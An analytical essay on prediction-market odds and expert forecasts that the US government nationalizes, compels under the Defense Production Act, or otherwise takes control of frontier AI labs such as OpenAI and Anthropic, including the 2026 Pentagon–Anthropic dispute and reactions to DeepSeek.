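The 13% comes from Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026). The figure was the same in an early copy with 65 traders and a Manifold copy with 68. One trader suggested that Trump would have to comment on the dispute before a DPA order was likely. Trump did comment, but he said the government didn't need Anthropic, which made an order to compel it less likely.

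A much larger market, Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* (2026), put the chance of DPA use at 9% in early March, with 566 traders. The figure was 6% in a later Manifold copy and 7% by April. This market's trading volume was about 360,000 mana, against less than 6,000 for the smaller one, so its odds deserve more trust.

A trader could also have profited from the gap between the two markets, at almost no risk, by buying NO at 87 on the smaller market and YES at 9 on the larger one. An order to compel Anthropic would almost certainly resolve the larger market's option YES as well as the smaller market. The smaller market had so little mana behind it that even a modest bet would have removed most of the profit, which may be why nobody made the trade.

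The larger market also had an option that required both a designation and DPA use. In late March it was at 3%, while DPA use was at 6% and an official designation was at 86%. If the two events had been independent, the joint price would have been about 5%. The 3% price implied that the chance of a designation would be about 50% if the DPA was used, down from 86% overall. Traders seem to have agreed that the two threats conflicted, though at such low prices, rounding alone could move the 50% by more than ten points in either direction.

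Both markets had a deadline of 1 July. The later court cases were about the designation, and no ruling concerned a DPA order against Anthropic, so the DPA option in the smaller market should have resolved NO. The larger market's DPA option was slightly ambiguous because it didn't mention Anthropic, and Trump invoked the act for the Pentagon's munitions suppliers in June. But the market was about the feud, so a sensible resolver would still choose NO.

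### OpenAI by mid-2030

In early 2025, traders gave a 31% to 32% chance that OpenAI would be nationalized or have the DPA "applied to it" by mid-2030. The 32% figure appears on a Manifold list from that January. These odds predate the dispute with Anthropic, so they don't reflect what traders later learned about Hegseth's willingness to make threats.

The question covers both nationalization, which would be drastic, and DPA use, which could be trivial. On Young's market, traders in mid-2025 gave OpenAI a 21% chance of hard nationalization by the start of 2030. If the same people had made both forecasts, about 11 of the 32 points would have represented DPA use without nationalization. This looks low if a routine priority order counts. OpenAI announced a contract for classified Pentagon work the day after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, and the Pentagon regularly attaches priority orders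 to its purchases. One such order could resolve the question YES without changing OpenAI's ownership or management.

Traders may have assumed that only a dramatic use of the DPA would count. They had some reason to, since Biden's reporting rules had already applied it to developers of large models and evidently hadn't settled the question.

A 2030 deadline also adds a political risk that the shorter markets didn't have. The act expires unless Congress renews it, and the latest extension that Rozenshtein mentions ran through September 2026. The administration was still announcing DPA spending in October. But in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warn that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. If a president used it harshly on one lab, Congress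 might narrow it before the next dispute.

### Weedkiller, missiles and refineries

Manifold's *Will the Defense Production Act be invoked in 2026?* was at 23% by 19 April. It resolves YES on any formal invocation, such as an executive order that delegates DPA powers to an agency or makes some material a national security priority, even if a court later overturns it. Threats don't count, and the rules don't mention AI.

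By those rules the answer was already YES. On 18 February, six days before Hegseth's ultimatum, Trump signed an order invoking the DPA for phosphorus and for herbicides based on glyphosate, a common weedkiller (Federal Register, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, 2026). The White House's text of the order (2026) declares both essential under section 101 and delegates the president's power over contracts and orders. Section 101 is the core of Title I, the part of the act that Hegseth was probably threatening to use on Anthropic.

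Two months later, traders were still selling YES at 23%. Only six people had traded, for a total of 155 mana, and presumably none of them knew about the weedkiller order. They may have had Anthropic in mind, since the price is close to the 23% for DPA use against Anthropic before the deadline, though that could be a coincidence.

Trump invoked the act again in a memo of 11 June. The memo deals with shortages of parts such as solid rocket motors and guidance systems, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). It involves no AI company and little compulsion. The Pentagon wants suppliers to make voluntary agreements about shared problems, which competition law might otherwise forbid. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, says the agreements let companies "work together, essentially collude" (Roque, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential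 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, 2026).

Labs could conceivably want the same protection one day, for example to agree on security standards or to slow down together. That would count as using the DPA on AI, even though it would not force any company to do anything.

In October the administration announced up to $150 million of DPA money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. If so, the chance of some invocation in any given year is close to 100%, so a forecast of one has almost nothing to do with AI. A useful forecasting question would have to specify that the government uses Title I to compel a frontier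 lab, and exclude routine priority orders.

### Anthropic's valuation

Anthropic wasn't publicly traded in February, so it had no stock market price that could reflect investors' fear of losing money in a government takeover. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) puts the company's value at $380 billion, but that figure didn't change from day to day.

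In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026), Scott Alexander described two markets on Anthropic's valuation that fell after Hegseth's announcement. On Ventuals, where traders bet on Anthropic's value at its initial public offering, the estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then partly recovered to 83%.

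Alexander concluded that traders expected little lasting harm to Anthropic. They gave the designation only a 28% chance of sticking. He also thought that Anthropic's narrow reading of the law was probably correct, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested too much in the company to let Hegseth enforce the broad reading even if the designation stuck. He estimated that roughly a tenth of Anthropic's business was at risk. But the dispute also brought publicity that took Claude from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first.

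The recovery is decent evidence that investors didn't expect the government to destroy Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about whether they expected a takeover, because the government may pay owners for what it takes. Suppose Anthropic is worth $550 billion if left alone, and the chance of a takeover rises from zero to 10%. If owners would get nothing in a takeover, the expected value of their stake falls by $55 billion. If they would get 90% of the value, it falls by only $5.5 billion, which is too small to notice in a market that had just moved by $75 billion and back.

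The prices are even harder to interpret because Friday's news included both the designation, which was bad for Anthropic, and the apparent end of the DPA threat, which was probably good. If traders had feared a DPA order, the recovery could partly reflect relief about that, as well as the benefit of the publicity.

Polymarket's odds also recovered only halfway. The chance of Anthropic falling short of $500 billion was 10% before the announcement and 17% after the rebound, while the Ventuals estimate had returned to its earlier level. The two prices are consistent if traders thought that a bad outcome had become more likely and that a good outcome would be even better than before. The bad outcomes could include a takeover with poor compensation, but also a lost court case or a delayed share sale.

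## Expert panels and historical base rates

Researchers can ask an expert panel about government control directly, instead of inferring its chances from a company's valuation. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, describes the most detailed such panel, a workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Assuming that the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold is developed in the US by the end of 2035, participants gave an average chance of 34% that a US government-led project will build it.

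### The participants and the question

The organizers listed 82 candidates, drawn from think tanks, relevant publications, former officials and their own contacts. They invited 26 people, and 11 came. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy who between them had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. The organizers wanted between 6 and 12 people because larger groups are hardly more accurate. In a group of 11, though, one person who raises their forecast by 33 percentage points raises the average by three.

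The three-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which lets participants learn from one another without having to agree. Participants read the definitions beforehand and began with some forecasting training. Each person then privately entered forecasts and reasons in an app. The organizers revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms and presented data on who had developed past technologies. After a discussion led by a facilitator from RAND, a research organization, participants gave their final forecasts. The headline figures are averages of these final forecasts.

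The forecast milestone, AIR-10, is an AI system that makes leading researchers ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new model architectures. In principle, a test could give some research teams ten weeks without any post-2022 AI and others one week with the new system, then have judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. Because this test may never be run, a panel of AI experts would decide whether a system qualifies. The definition excludes chip design and the engineering of large training runs, so AI as a whole could advance less than ten times faster.

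The organizers thought other definitions of advanced AI were too vague, covered only one kind of impact (such as military or economic), or might describe a system that wasn't highly transformative. AIR-10 also matches Aschenbrenner's idea of AGI, a system that can compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. But several participants pointed out that a research speed-up inside a company may not attract much attention in Washington, and that the government might act only when a later system does something more alarming.

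For a project to count as government-led, the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model. It must also acquire the finished model and be able to use it as it sees fit, although the company may keep a copy. If the president can halt a company's training run but never does, and the company releases the model as planned, the project doesn't count because the government hasn't acquired the model. A law that makes companies hand over copies of militarily important models isn't enough either, because it gives the government no control over training. A project could count if the government had both powers, even if it never bought a share in the company. The voluntary access channel in the June 2026 executive order gives the government neither power.

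### What the participants expected

The participants also split their forecasts between five forms of government-led project.

| Form | Average chance | A reason in favour | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | The government avoids picking a winner and can use talent from across the industry | Rival companies may struggle to work together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection, and may avoid harsher treatment later | Its cybersecurity will probably be worse than a government lab's |
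| Government lab from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in computing power and talent |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick and decisive action | Many employees might resign |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | An adversary's breakthrough could call for a fast response | Companies are already trying to build such a system |

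The more voluntary forms, consortium and contractor, make up 23 of the 34 points. Participants thought Washington would prefer less coercive options for ideological and practical reasons. They noted that "consortium" was a very broad category, covering any combination of labs, public or private. A consortium might not need much federal money, since the government could coordinate work the companies were already paying for.

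The 4% for nationalization covers only projects that start in a private lab and move to a government lab before they succeed. If the Treasury buys most of a company in 2028 and the company starts the decisive training run in 2029, the project counts as a government lab project. If the nationalized company works with a private one, the project counts as a consortium project. Projects involving nationalized companies could therefore make up as many as 22 of the 34 percentage points for government-led projects (14 + 4 + 4). The 34% excludes any takeover after the breakthrough, even one a week later.

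The argument against compulsion has held up less well than the others. Two participants thought the government wouldn't need to force companies to build something they already wanted to build. But the Pentagon later threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, which the company was already selling to it.

The main reason given for expecting a government-led project was national security, particularly if China seemed close to catching up. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than lead. Four also thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had organized a project. Three expected officials to acquire an AI system only once it existed and they could see its strategic importance.

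The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Forecasters with strong records beat subject experts on questions about the next year or so, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure. But there is much less evidence about questions a decade ahead, and the experts knew more about how the government works. There were only five experts, so the gap would halve if one of them lowered their forecast by 30 points.

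Participants also gave a 90% interval, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. The organizers asked each of them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information, and to give a range that had a 90% chance of containing that forecaster's answer. The interval measures how unsure participants were of their own forecasts. It doesn't account for how much their answers differed, or for the possibility that workshops like this one are a poor way to predict such events.

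Participants gave a 46% chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project. Multiplying by the 34% chance of such a project gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project and an 18% chance of a civilian one. National security would be the main motive for such a project, and the Pentagon has a large budget. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and military control might shut out the foreign researchers that leading labs depend on.

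The discussion changed few minds. Participants' initial forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones, and the individual changes were fairly small on average. The average width of their intervals barely changed, from 49 to 50 points. Participants still disagreed after hearing one another's best arguments, so the 34% is an average of different views rather than a consensus.

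### What past technologies suggest

The data that participants saw during the workshop pointed to a much higher figure. It covered 35 American innovations in five groups, and the share that came from government-led projects varied greatly between them:

- 23% of historically significant AI models
- 40% of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy
- 57% of dual-use technologies, which can help or harm
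- 63% of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build
- 78% of megaprojects that cost more than 0.1% of national income

AIR-10 arguably belongs in all five groups. A forecaster would start from 23% if they saw it as the next AI model, but from 78% if they focused on its cost. With the groups weighted equally, the organizers' statistical tool gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts in response to the data, but their final average was still 25 percentage points below the tool's estimate. They evidently thought the past was an unreliable guide because today's private labs lead in talent and computing power. None of the cases in the data was a nationalization, and one participant gave this as a reason to think nationalization unlikely.

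A separate base-rate study found that the US government controlled 28% of major innovations. It used an earlier list by Anderson-Samways, which started with the automobile in 1886 and ended in 2023. The list included general-purpose technologies, dual-use technologies and ambitious scientific goals, but had no separate groups for megaprojects or AI models. An innovation counted as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. The first synthetic virus scored 1, the laser scored 0, and the electronic computer scored 0.33 because several groups had developed it under different arrangements. The scores added up to 7.7 out of 27.5 innovations.

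The two datasets also treat foreign inventions differently. The workshop included only technologies developed solely in the US, because its question was conditional on AIR-10 being American. The base-rate study included the automobile, a foreign invention, and scored it zero. Its 28% is therefore closer to the chance that the US government controls the first AGI, wherever it is built. The rate for American inventions alone should be higher.

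The author found no clear decline in the government's role since the Manhattan Project. The rate was higher during the world wars and the Cold War (35%) than in peacetime (19%), and higher for innovations that would cost more than a billion dollars as a share of today's economy (38%) than for cheaper ones (24%). Since frontier AI is expensive, the author tried counting each costly case three times, which raised the overall rate only to 31%.

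These comparisons rely on very small groups. The 38% is three cases out of eight, so changing the score of one would make it 25% or 50%. Even if every score is right, chance could produce gaps as large as those between war and peace or between costly and cheap. Treating the whole list as a random sample gives the 28% a margin of error of about 17 points in either direction.

### Aircraft and the human genome

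A reader of the study objected that the scores were wrong. The aeroplane scored zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government in the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scored zero, although the US government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project.

The author replied that most of the scores came from Anderson-Samways, who had treated the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane. The brothers had no government ties at the time. The author considered the scores approximate but reasonable on average. The critic answered that by the same logic AI could never count as government-controlled, because scientists had invented neural networks with minimal government involvement. The author conceded that it was unclear which stage of AGI development would be crucial, and therefore thought scoring a mix of early and late stages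 was acceptable. Ideally, somebody would score government control at every stage of each technology and weight the stages by their importance for AGI.

The aeroplane score is defensible if the question is who builds the first working version. The critic's point matters more for forecasts of nationalization, because the government can direct an industry decades after private inventors started it. The genome objection is harder to answer, because the Human Genome Project was itself the attempt to reach the goal, and the author's reply about the Wright brothers doesn't explain its score. The workshop's data excludes the project because other countries took part, so the problem doesn't arise there.

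The table shows how the rate changes with different scores, assuming that each innovation counts as one full case.

| Change to the scores | Controlled cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| Either the aeroplane or the genome scores 1 | 8.7 of 27.5 | 32% |
| Both score 1 | 9.7 of 27.5 | 35% |
| Genome and automobile left out as not purely American | 7.7 of 25.5 | 30% |
| Same, and the aeroplane scores 1 | 8.7 of 25.5 | 34% |
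| Synthetic virus scores 0 instead of 1 | 6.7 of 27.5 | 24% |

Each full case moves the rate by almost four points. Accepting both of the critic's corrections adds seven points, which is noticeable but well within the margin of error. The rate would reach 50% only after six such corrections. The 34% in one row matches the workshop's average by coincidence.

The corrections weaken the comparison between war and peace more. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and scientists decoded the genome after the Cold War, so both are peacetime cases. If both score 1, the peacetime rate rises from 19% to 36%, slightly above the wartime rate of 35%. The critic might prefer to date the aeroplane to the Second World War, which would make the rates 39% in wartime and 30% in peacetime. This evidence gives a forecaster who expects a cold war with China little reason to raise the odds of a state project, although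 the workshop's participants had other good reasons to think rivalry matters.

### Other panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records. Its closest question to nationalization or a state AGI project is whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The median top forecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

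The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The restriction didn't count because the model had already been released, so a forecaster who expected the government to step in within days would have been right about its willingness to act, but the question would still have resolved NO. Blocking a release also gives the government much less control than running a lab, so the 50% is at most a rough guide to officials' willingness to interfere.

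Foreign policy experts tend to expect power to move towards the labs. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035, and almost 70% expect frontier labs to be the most powerful of those actors. These figures are shares of respondents and shouldn't be read as probabilities. They also have no clear implication for nationalization, since a government that is losing leverage may be too weak to take over a lab, or may take one over to regain leverage. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments handle AI, which fits the workshop participant's view that a sudden disaster could lead to nationalization.

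RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants were told that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the scenario, a leading American company then said that it had reached AGI and asked for direct government support. Participants stressed that the government needed a better understanding of frontier AI and a framework for working with the companies. The exercise illustrates how people might respond to such a crisis but doesn't estimate how likely the crisis is. Because the company approaches the government, the scenario is closer to the workshop's contractor path than to a seizure.

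### From a conditional forecast to a market price

The workshop's 34% assumes that AIR-10 arrives in the US by the end of 2035, which lets policy experts answer without predicting how fast AI will advance. Market prices have no such condition, so a YES contract on government control pays nothing if the deadline passes without AGI or a takeover. The 34% therefore can't be compared directly with Kalshi's 40% for government control before 2030, or with the 20% that Metaculus forecasters gave in autumn 2025 for control before 2029.

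To remove the condition, a forecaster multiplies by the chance that it is met:

chance of a government-led AIR-10 by 2035 = 34% × chance that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by 2035

Experts disagree widely about the second number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Together, these imply a 20% chance by 2039, or perhaps 15% by 2035. These figures are probably much too low for AIR-10, because the panel's definition of AGI requires beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk-based occupation at a reasonable cost. The experts also seem to underestimate the pace of AI. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks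 with 80% reliability, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

National security practitioners expect AGI much sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them. Their median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. Treating the best guess as a 50% chance and interpolating linearly gives about 65% by 2035. Another country might build AGI first, so 60% is a reasonable example of the probability that AGI is built by 2035 and the US builds it first.

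| Example chance of AIR-10 in the US by 2035 | Multiplied by 34% |
|---|---|
| 15% (from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 5% |
| 60% (from the national security practitioners) | 20% |
| 90% (someone who expects AIR-10 within a few years) | 31% |

The 34% thus yields results from 5% to 31%. The last row is probably too high, because the 34% depends on when AIR-10 arrives. Several participants thought that an early date would leave the government too little time. Someone might put the chance of a government-led project at 20% if AIR-10 arrives before 2030 and 48% if it arrives later, which averages 34% if the two periods are equally likely. Using those estimates, a reader who is 90% sure that AIR-10 will arrive before 2030 would multiply 90% by 20% and get 18%.

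The result still isn't a forecast of what Kalshi's contract covers, because the government can take control of a company without leading the project that builds AIR-10, and can do so if AIR-10 never arrives. It can also build AIR-10 in a laboratory of its own without controlling any private company. To get from the workshop to a price, a trader needs estimates for all of these cases. Here is an example for control before 2030:

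- There is a 50% chance that AIR-10 arrives in the US before 2030.
- If it does, there is a 12% chance that the government controls a private company or project that builds it. This is the 20% above, minus government labs and looser partnerships.
- There is a further 25% chance that the government takes control of a company in some other way, most likely after seeing what the new system can do.
- If AIR-10 doesn't arrive, there is an 8% chance of control for other reasons, such as a bankruptcy.

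The total is 0.5 × (12% + 25%) + 0.5 × 8%, or about 22%. To reach Kalshi's 40% with the other numbers unchanged, the trader would have to raise the 25% to 60%. Both traders could agree with every number from the workshop, because its questions were only about projects that the government leads from before the breakthrough. Three of the 11 participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it, but they were not asked whether that would mean taking over the company or just buying a copy.

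## How the odds moved after DeepSeek and other shocks

The workshop's participants expected national security to be the main reason for a government-led project, particularly if China seemed close to catching up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made China look close. Most Manifold prices on nationalization barely moved, and the price in the most heavily traded market fell. That market had risen 15 points after an essay came out in June 2024.

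### Dating the prices

The comparisons below rely on stored copies of Manifold pages, not on records of each trade, and a copy can show data much older than its date. The copy of Carlini's market dated 18 December 2025 shows six traders and 102 mana in trading volume, but a copy from the previous July shows seven traders and 131 mana. Neither total can go down, so the "December" prices must be from July or earlier.

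A copy of a market page can't be newer than its date, so the "before" prices do predate the shocks. But a copy can be older than its date, so an "after" price needs other evidence of its age, which the comments sometimes provide. In the Manifold copy of the OpenAI control market dated 13 April 2025, a post about Aschenbrenner's essay is shown as ten months old. The essay came out on 4 June 2024, so the copy is from April.

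As with the SpaceX contract, part of any fall may come from the approaching deadline alone. If a price stays flat for a year, traders have in effect raised their estimate of the monthly risk.

### An essay in June 2024

According to a note on its chart, Manifold's OpenAI control market rose 15 points on 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The government had done nothing new. Traders were responding to his argument, which he also made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast at about the same time.

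Fifteen points is a large change for one essay, though an argument can be a good reason to change a forecast, especially when it comes from a former OpenAI researcher who might know how officials were thinking. The essay probably also affected who was trading, since people who came to the market because they had just read it were more likely than average to agree with it. An older comment on the market took the opposite view, pointing out that the government had never taken direct control of social media companies, despite their strategic value, and saying it didn't need to.

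The rise doesn't seem to have lasted. The price fell from 37% at the end of November 2024 to 30% in April 2025 and 21% by February 2026. If the estimated monthly risk had stayed constant, the shorter time left would have lowered the price only to 30% by February 2026, so the other nine points reflect a lower estimate of the risk.

The market on control of Anthropic has the same rules as the OpenAI market. A Manifold copy from September 2024 had it at 22%, 15 points below OpenAI's price that November. A Manifold copy from a year later had it at 23%, and it was still there in April 2026. The table converts these prices into a monthly risk.

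| Company | Autumn 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% a month | 0.5% a month |
| Anthropic | 0.4% a month | 0.6% a month |

The two companies' prices started far apart and ended nearly level. We would expect this if the essay had pushed OpenAI's price too high and the effect then wore off. It could also mean that traders came to see Anthropic as more exposed, since it was the company in dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026.

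The price in the Anthropic market may also have been stuck, because one trader could have kept it from rising above 25%. At some point that trader placed a standing offer to bet 3,000 mana on NO at 25%, explaining, "I really think this will not happen." The offer covered 4,000 NO shares at 0.75 mana each, so other traders would have had to spend 1,000 mana on the matching YES shares before the price could go any higher. The market's total trading by April 2026 was only about 2,300 mana, according to Manifold.

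### The commission's recommendation

The US-China commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024. This was closer to an official act than an essay, but its effect on prices is harder to measure because there is no OpenAI market price from just before the recommendation. That market was at 37% by the end of the month.

The recommendation most clearly affected which questions people asked. One Manifold user opened a market on whether Congress would fund an AI initiative "as proposed by" the commission. Nathan Young opened a market on hard and soft nationalization on 9 December, a few weeks after the commission's report, though possibly for other reasons. New markets have no earlier price, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

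Only the Anthropic control market has prices from before and after the recommendation: 22% in September 2024 and 23% a year later. The passage of time alone should have lowered the price to about 18%, so the underlying odds may have risen by about five points. But the same twelve months included DeepSeek's release, a change of president and many other events, and the market grew from seven traders to only 14.

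### DeepSeek and the week of 20 January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, apparently at a much lower cost. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they would spend $500 billion on American data centres, a plan called Stargate. A comparison of prices before and after R1's release therefore also captures any effects of the new administration and Stargate.

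| Question on Manifold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A top US lab nationalized by the end of 2030 | 42% (17 January) | 42% (23 February) |
| OpenAI nationalized or subject to the DPA by mid-2030 | 32% (17 January) | 31% (23 February) |
| US or Britain nationalizes a frontier lab by 2035 | 44% (17 January) | 45% (23 February) |
| Any frontier firm, hard nationalization (Young) | 45% (3 January) | 47% (26 June) |
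| Any frontier firm, soft nationalization (Young) | 78% (3 January) | 78% (26 June) |
| Government control of OpenAI | 37% (30 November) | 30% (13 April) |
| AGI project on Aschenbrenner's terms | 40% (16 December) | 35% (31 January) |

The April and June prices certainly date from after DeepSeek's release. The Manifold copy of Young's market from June has six-month-old comments, and the market opened in December.

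The prices dated 23 February come from a Manifold list that also has the Congress funding market at 8%. That market was at 32% in a list dated 31 January, and traders' comments suggest that they sold because of Stargate. The later list is therefore probably from after Stargate, and the earlier one is probably from before it, despite its date. OpenAI's fall from 32% to 31% already appears in the earlier list, so DeepSeek probably didn't cause it.

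The AGI project market is the most doubtful case. Its 35% also comes from a Manifold copy dated 31 January, which may be just as old. The newest comment in that copy describes the government encouraging large technology companies to buy infrastructure and chips. This sounds like a reaction to Stargate, but it could date from December.

### Why the prices hardly moved

Thin trading explains most of the flat prices. The market on the year of the first nationalization had three traders and the same total trading volume in mid-January and late February. Nobody bet between those dates, so its unchanged prices don't show what people thought of DeepSeek. Young's market gained one trader and about 600 mana in trading volume over nearly six months.

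Between the end of November and mid-April, the OpenAI control market gained 17 traders and about 7,000 mana of trading, and its price fell seven points. The shorter time left for a takeover explains about two of those points. If DeepSeek had convinced people that Washington would soon take over OpenAI, this market's price should have risen.

One explanation is that traders saw no new political will to nationalize. A strong Chinese model affects the odds only if US officials respond by taking control. That week's most visible American project was privately funded. DeepSeek had also given its model away, so seizing an American lab would not have kept that level of capability from China.

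Another possibility is that DeepSeek raised the odds while Stargate and the new administration lowered them. Trump had just revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI developers, which suggested lighter regulation. These opposing effects could well explain the fall in the OpenAI market, but they explain the flat prices poorly, because they would have had to cancel out to within a point on several questions.

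A sensible reaction to DeepSeek might have been small, because traders already expected China to make progress. Suppose they saw a 60% chance that China would alarm Washington before the end of 2030, and gave nationalization a 50% chance if that happened and 30% if it didn't. The overall odds would then be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%, which was the market's actual price for a top lab. If R1 had raised the chance of alarm from 60% to 80%, the price should have risen to 46%. The market had at most 39 traders, and none had much to gain from correcting a four-point error with a bet that would take almost six years to pay out.

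There is a good argument that DeepSeek should have lowered the price of the AGI project market, because of the market's trillion-dollar spending test. Nvidia's shares fell because R1 seemed to show that good models needed less computing than investors had thought, and a government that can build what it wants for $100 billion has less reason to spend a trillion. If the 35% really is from the end of January, DeepSeek could explain some of the five-point fall, since the passage of time accounts for only one point.

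My best guess is therefore that nobody cared enough to trade on most of these markets, and that the people who did trade on OpenAI saw little sign that the US government wanted to run it.

Metaculus forecasters may have reacted more. On Anthony's question about a Manhattan or Apollo project, the median start date moved about six months earlier between the end of December 2024 and the end of October 2025. The expected wait shrank from 41 months to 25, although only ten months had passed. DeepSeek could have contributed, because a Chinese project would presumably count toward the question. But ten months is too long a window to attribute the change to any single event, and 18 more forecasters also joined the question during it.

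### Would Congress pay for it?

The market on whether Congress would fund a Manhattan-style AI programme by 30 June had the largest fall of early 2025, from 32% to 8% by late February. If the chance of funding in any given week had stayed constant, the shorter time left before the deadline would have lowered the odds only to about 28%.

When a trader raised Stargate in the comments on Manifold, the market's creator replied that it would count if Congress added money. Traders then worked out that Stargate's $500 billion was private. One sold 465 mana of YES shares, a large sale for a market with about 6,000 mana of trading in its whole history, and wrote that Trump's involvement "looks like it's just for PR".

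But the rules changed at the same time. A trader asked whether the Pentagon giving OpenAI $100 million for "AGI-like capabilities" would count if the money came from the annual spending bill. The creator thought that might be reasonable, then settled on a threshold of $50 billion to $100 billion, which went into the rules on 22 January, the day after the Stargate announcement. On 28 January the creator added that the market would resolve on what was publicly known at the deadline, so a secret appropriation would not count. Both changes made YES less likely, and there is no way to tell how much of the fall was due to them and how much to Stargate.

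Some traders thought Stargate made government involvement more likely in the long run. One suggested that the military could logically let companies build the infrastructure and "come in at the mid-stage". Another pointed out that Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic were not part of Stargate and would probably start similar projects. If these traders were right, the announcement should have lowered the odds of Congress paying for a programme and raised the odds of a later takeover.

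The price was 4% in mid-April and 5% in a copy of the Manifold page from late May, when the market had 13 traders. That was a little high for five weeks before the deadline, since April's 4% should have shrunk to about 2% as the deadline approached. Only about 100 mana had been traded since mid-April.

Congress passed a large budget bill in early July, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to APS News' *Congress passes reconciliation bill, with impacts for R&D* (2025). One section provides $150 million for AI models for science and engineering, including early work on "self-improving" ones, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025). The signing came four days after the market's deadline, and the funding was 0.3% of the lowest amount that would have counted, so the market should have resolved NO under its own rules.

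### The Genesis Mission and the rise to 65%

Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025). Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reports that the order's text compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. Carlini's market has "Manhattan Project" in its title, so the comparison should have moved its odds if a label could move a market.

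Genesis had no visible effect on the Manifold market. Prices for 2028 and later are identical in copies of the market from July and mid-December. If traders had thought that Genesis met the $10 billion test, the "by 2026" answer would have jumped towards 100%, but it fell to 8%. The remaining 8% probably reflects some doubt about how the creator would judge Genesis, or traders not bothering to sell, because hardly anyone can have expected a new $10 billion project in the last two weeks of the year. The December copy could show prices from before the order, but the April 2026 copy looks identical, and it is unlikely that both are that out of date.

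Metaculus forecasts barely moved either. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median start date on the Manhattan or Apollo question moved later by only three months, and the forecast chance that a government project will build the first AGI stayed at 11%. Those twelve months included Genesis, the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, the restriction on Fable 5 and the talks about public stakes. Each question gained only two or three new forecasters, so the most likely reason is that most earlier forecasters had not revisited them.

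The big exception is Manifold's market on whether a top US lab will be nationalized by the end of 2030, which rose from 42% in February 2025 to 65% by 19 June 2026. The shorter time remaining should have lowered the odds to 34%, so the underlying rise was about 31 points.

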